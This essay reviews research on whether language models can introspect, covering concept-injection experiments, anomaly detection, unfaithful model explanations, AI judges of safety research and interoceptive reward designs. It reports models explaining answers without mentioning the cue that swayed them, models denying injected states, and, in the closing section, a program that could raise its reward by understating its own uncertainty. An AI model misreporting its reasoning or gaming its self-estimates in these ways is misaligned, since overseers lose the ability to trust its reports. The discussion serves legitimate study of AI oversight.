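Felix Binder and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained models to predict facts about their own answers to hypothetical questions, such as the second character of an answer. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on the same facts did. Comșa and Shanahan note that the effect was small and held only for short tasks. The models also needed special training, so the result is weak evidence about a model that a clinic might buy.

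### Injecting a concept

A self-report is hard to check if nobody knows the right answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gets around this problem by putting a known state into the model. Anthropic first published the experiment in 2025.

1. The experimenter records the numbers inside the model just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and subtracts the average numbers for other words. If "bread" gives (5, 1, 3) and the average is (2, 1, 4), the difference is (3, 0, −1). This difference is the *concept vector* for bread.
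2. A prompt informs the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into it, and asks whether it detects one.
3. In some trials, the experimenter multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the numbers at one layer of the network while the model answers. In control trials, the experimenter adds nothing.
4. A second model checks whether the answer makes sense, reports an injected thought before mentioning the word, and identifies the right concept.

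When researchers injected a concept at the best layer and strength, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected it about 20% of the time. In 100 control trials with no injection, Anthropic's released Claude models never reported an injected thought. In the most striking failures, the concept affected the answer but the model denied noticing it. After an injection of "ocean", one model denied detecting any injected thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

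Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes. That dependence must run inside the model, so that the model isn't just reading its own earlier words, as Gemini did when it judged its temperature. Finally, the model must in some way register that it is in the state, and not merely have an urge to say "bread". The experiment supports the first three conditions well, at least in the successful trials. Lindsey admits that the evidence for the fourth is only indirect. It is that the model answered "yes" when asked about injected thoughts, which takes more than an urge to mention bread. The models' other remarks, such as that a thought felt "overly intense", may be pure invention.

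An injection might also make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question, a problem that *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) raises for all tests of this form. Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and the models did not say "yes" more often. Asking *where* the injection is also avoids the problem, because a tendency to say "yes" doesn't help a model answer that question. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), the small model Gemma-3-12B picked the right position 84% of the time for one set of injections, but only 18% for another.

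Most of the follow-ups from 2026 use open models, because anyone can alter the numbers inside them, so they don't show how well the strongest models at the end of 2026 would do. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports modest detection rates and no false alarms under several wordings of the question. It also traces how detection works in Gemma3-27B. Some parts of the network respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other parts that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Different parts, in later layers, identify the concept. Before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the model reported a thought in about 40% of trials whether or not there had been an injection, so it could not tell the difference.

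That training also seems to teach models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. The added false alarms might outweigh the better detection in practice. Suppose that something disturbs a model in 1 run out of 100, and that the rates are the same as in the experiment. In 10,000 runs, the altered model would catch about 64 of the 100 disturbances and raise about 723 false alarms. The original model would catch about 11 and raise few false alarms or none. A "yes" from the original model is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, but the model misses so many disturbances that a "no" is very weak evidence that nothing is.

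Models that accept images can also notice a disturbance without identifying it. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injected concepts, 9% of random disturbances and nothing when there was no injection, but it named the right concept in only 3.3% of trials. When the researchers injected a concept without asking about thoughts, the model mentioned it more often, in 8.7% of trials.

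Models can leave some internal states almost entirely unreported, even when the information needed to report them is present. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a "pain" state into a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could still read it from the model's internal activity at the point where the answer forms. They could also train the model to name the state without error. When asked without that training, however, the model reported pain hardly more often than in control trials, and the largest difference was 2.2 percentage points.

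### Noticing that something is odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the models in these experiments may detect only that something is unusual. In Lindsey's trials, something was odd exactly when the model's internal activity had been altered, so the success rate cannot show which of the two the model detects. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they injected nothing but began the prompt with a sentence like "You are obsessed with bread."

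Two of the models tested, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But both also often classified the strange prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered "someone manipulated the text" as a third answer, Llama performed close to chance and mostly chose "injected thought", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

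This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the models are inspecting their own activity, but it matters less for supervision. Someone who suddenly feels hot may not know whether they have a fever or the room is too warm, but they have still noticed something worth checking. An alarm that goes off for both tampered activity and tampered prompts could likewise be useful to the clinic, as long as nobody uses it to determine which one occurred.

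Singh and colleagues also argue, more generally, that success rates alone cannot establish introspection in the strong sense. A programmer could write a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a network get too large. The rule might detect injections perfectly, yet nobody would say it reflects on itself. They conclude that researchers also need to find out how the model produces its reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* begins that work, although the parts it found could still amount to an elaborate version of the rule.

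Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, object that the form of the report is also borrowed. Language models are trained on many human descriptions of noticing a thought. A mechanism that detects anomalies could link a disturbance to one of these stock phrases without representing the state as the model's own. In that case, "I notice a thought about bread" would correctly signal a disturbance, but the wording would come from human descriptions.

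To avoid this, Wu and Xiao trained small networks that had never encountered human language. In their game, each of two agents holds a private number that the other needs, and they can exchange only a few meaningless tokens. Each agent then gets back an echo of what it sent. A quarter of the time, a random token replaces the original. Speaking carries a small penalty, so agents do better to stay silent unless something went wrong.

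The agents learned to check the echo of their own messages. When the researchers altered the echo of an agent's message, the agent became 23 percentage points more likely to speak at the next step. Other agents, given a fake echo made of tokens they had sent in a different game, learned to ignore it. The researchers could also read from an agent's internal activity which token it had meant to send, even when a different one had gone out. Wu and Xiao contrast the agents with a thermostat, whose target temperature comes from a person, because the agents compare the echo with a message they chose themselves, in a code nobody designed.

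So a program can learn to monitor its own output without having a body or copying what people have written about themselves. The ability is narrow, though, and the agents had a reason to use it only because the researchers chose the reward. An enactivist would add that nothing is at stake for these agents. Wu and Xiao do not claim that the agents are conscious.

### People misreport their reasons too

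People can be wrong about why they made a choice, which one might not expect if self-knowledge required a body. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right, and only 12% the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, the shoppers talked about the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

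Language models, too, have explained their answers without mentioning what influenced them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models a series of multiple-choice examples where the first answer was always correct. The models then tended to pick the first answer to new questions. In their explanations, they generally defended the answer on its merits and didn't mention its position.

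In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in some trials they used sleight of hand to swap in the other photograph. People noticed only about 13% of these swaps straight away. In many of the other swapped trials, people explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only that face had. The researchers named this *choice blindness*.

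Lindsey ran a comparable test on Claude. The experimenter inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's previous answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident, so it noticed a kind of swap that people often miss. But if the experimenter also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity from before that answer, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended. This suggests that the model checks the word against its earlier internal activity, not just against the text. Someone who can alter that activity could therefore mislead the model about its own intentions.

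These figures do not show that models know themselves better than people do. Swapping a photograph differs from injecting a concept, and no psychologist can place a chosen thought in someone's brain and then ask whether they notice it. People are also much better at reporting some things, such as whether they are in pain, than at reporting the causes of their choices.

Accurate self-reports, however, are neither necessary nor sufficient for being a knowing subject. The shoppers were certainly knowing subjects, yet they were wrong about why they chose the stockings. Singh and colleagues' imaginary rule could be right every time without knowing anything. So neither passing nor failing these tests settles whether a model is a knowing subject. Reliabilists and enactivists could accept every number in this research and still disagree about whether the model knows anything.

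Clinics may do better not to depend on AI systems' self-reports at all. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, argue from an embodied-cognition position that an explanation is useful when people can act on it and check what happens. One of their examples is a rule for sending patients with chest pain to a heart specialist on the same day. A patient gets 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of a protein called troponin and half a point for being over 65, and loses 1 point if the pain clearly has another cause. Patients with at least 2 points are referred. A 70-year-old with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points. If the troponin result then comes back high, the score rises to 2.5, and everyone can see why the decision changed. A chatbot in the same clinic gives fluent reasons for its advice, but when a doctor asks what would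 reverse it, the chatbot answers that it depends on the overall picture.

Pafla and colleagues also warn that researchers who look inside a model may find their own concepts there rather than the model's. Concept injection is open to this worry because the experimenter chooses the word "bread" and builds the vector. The worry has less force when the model itself names bread in reply, although it does so only one time in five. If the backup supervisor claims that it would reject a scrambled file, an engineer can still test the claim as Pafla and colleagues recommend, by scrambling a file and checking whether the supervisor rejects it.

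### Judging research with and without a score

Overseeing an operation also involves judging it. Much of the recent evidence on how well AI systems judge work concerns research on AI safety.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known faults of language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data to improve a model's scores on several safety benchmarks without making it much less capable. Their best methods reduced the faults significantly and worked better than ideas from experienced researchers. The gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

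This is strong evidence that programs can find and correct faults in other programs when a test exists for the fault. How much it means for safety depends on the tests. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* notes that such evaluations are only proxies for models' real-world behavior, and that nobody had checked whether the gains survive extensive further training. Rafiee and Sutton ask whose criteria a system uses, and here the criteria belonged to people.

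Judging a proposal before anyone has carried it out is harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers which of two research proposals they preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the test includes only judgements in which they reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs. *TASTE* estimates that an experienced researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

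The model's score is not impressive, since guessing would give 50%. It corresponds to about 55 pairs out of 92, and tossing a coin for each pair would do at least that well about 4% of the time.

Neither the agents that reduced the faults nor the models that judged the proposals had bodies, so the lack of a body cannot explain why programs did well at one task and badly at the other. A defender of embodiment could answer that only the harder task, where people are still ahead, requires a body, but those people were also experienced researchers. Giving the 92 pairs to people with no research experience would help separate the two explanations. If they also scored about 50%, the gap would be due to experience.

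The judges more likely lacked a clear standard. The agents had benchmark scores to aim at, while the judges were asked only which proposal was better, a question on which even confident experts sometimes disagree. The test measures agreement with those experts, not whether the preferred project would have succeeded, so a model could lose points for a correct choice. A commenter on *TASTE* doubted that the judges had the resources to form a considered opinion at all.

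Feedback probably matters as well. Experienced researchers have seen many projects fail and have had years to connect those failures with the original plans. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes an attempt to give a model similar feedback. The team collected points in long tasks where a program had to choose between two directions, and used the recorded outcome to label the better one. A model trained to judge such choices better then advised another program on new tasks, and that program's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%. This kind of judgement can therefore improve without a body, at least for tasks that end in clear success or failure.

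*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by six language models with papers that people later published in 2026. Expert reviewers, who did not know which were which, judged the models' proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in chances of success. The models often identified the topics that researchers were working on, but rarely their concrete methods. One would expect these results if training teaches models a great deal about how good proposals read but, for lack of feedback, much less about how projects turn out.

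The clinic is in a better position than the safety researchers because it can restore a backup and see whether the records are intact. A supervisor that learned from the results of such tests would have both a standard and feedback. Its success rate would show how far the staff could rely on it for faults like those in the tests, but not whether it is a knowing subject.

### Signals from inside the body

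Defenders of embodiment can still argue that people monitor themselves partly through *interoception*, the sensing of the body's internal condition. A racing heart or a tight stomach may alert someone that they are less sure than they thought.

Some evidence suggests that bodily arousal can affect how sure people feel, even when it carries no information about whether they are right. In 2016 Micah Allen and colleagues asked people which way a cloud of dots was moving and how confident they were. People were less confident when the dots moved in more varied directions. In some trials the researchers first showed a disgusted face, which was unrelated to the dots and appeared too briefly for anyone to notice. The face made people's hearts speed up and their pupils widen, and the varied motion then reduced their confidence by less.

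Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, reviews related findings, for example that people's reaction times depend on the moment in the heartbeat at which something happens, and proposes building an analogue into AI systems. The program would keep track of its own condition through variables such as its energy supply, its temperature, the strain on its motors and its uncertainty. Each variable has a range in which it should stay. The program's reward is then

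reward = task reward − λ × cost,

where the cost measures how far the variables are outside their ranges and λ sets how much that matters.

Suppose the clinic's supervisor can check tonight's backup now, for a task reward of 1, or wait an hour, for a reward of 0.6. Checking now would overload the computer and incur a penalty of 1.5, while waiting would incur none. If λ is 0.5, checking now is worth 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25, which is less than 0.6, so the supervisor should wait. The same variables could change how the program makes decisions. When its condition gets worse, it could lower its temperature, in the sense explained above, and stick to actions it expects to work, or raise it and look for new ones.

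Candia-Rivera proposes a design with examples but reports no experiment, so the proposal provides no evidence yet that programs of this kind would know themselves better. It also supports premise (2) less than its biological language suggests. Candia-Rivera defines artificial interoception by a signal's function in the system, not its physical origin, and the possible signals include uncertainty estimates and prediction errors, which a program on an ordinary server has. Candia-Rivera also states that the framework does not imply subjective experience.

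The design poses a particular risk for supervision. If the reward falls whenever the program's estimate of its own uncertainty is too high, the program can increase its reward either by opening more files to find out whether they are sound or by learning to produce lower estimates. Only an outside check, such as restoring a backup, would reveal which it had done.
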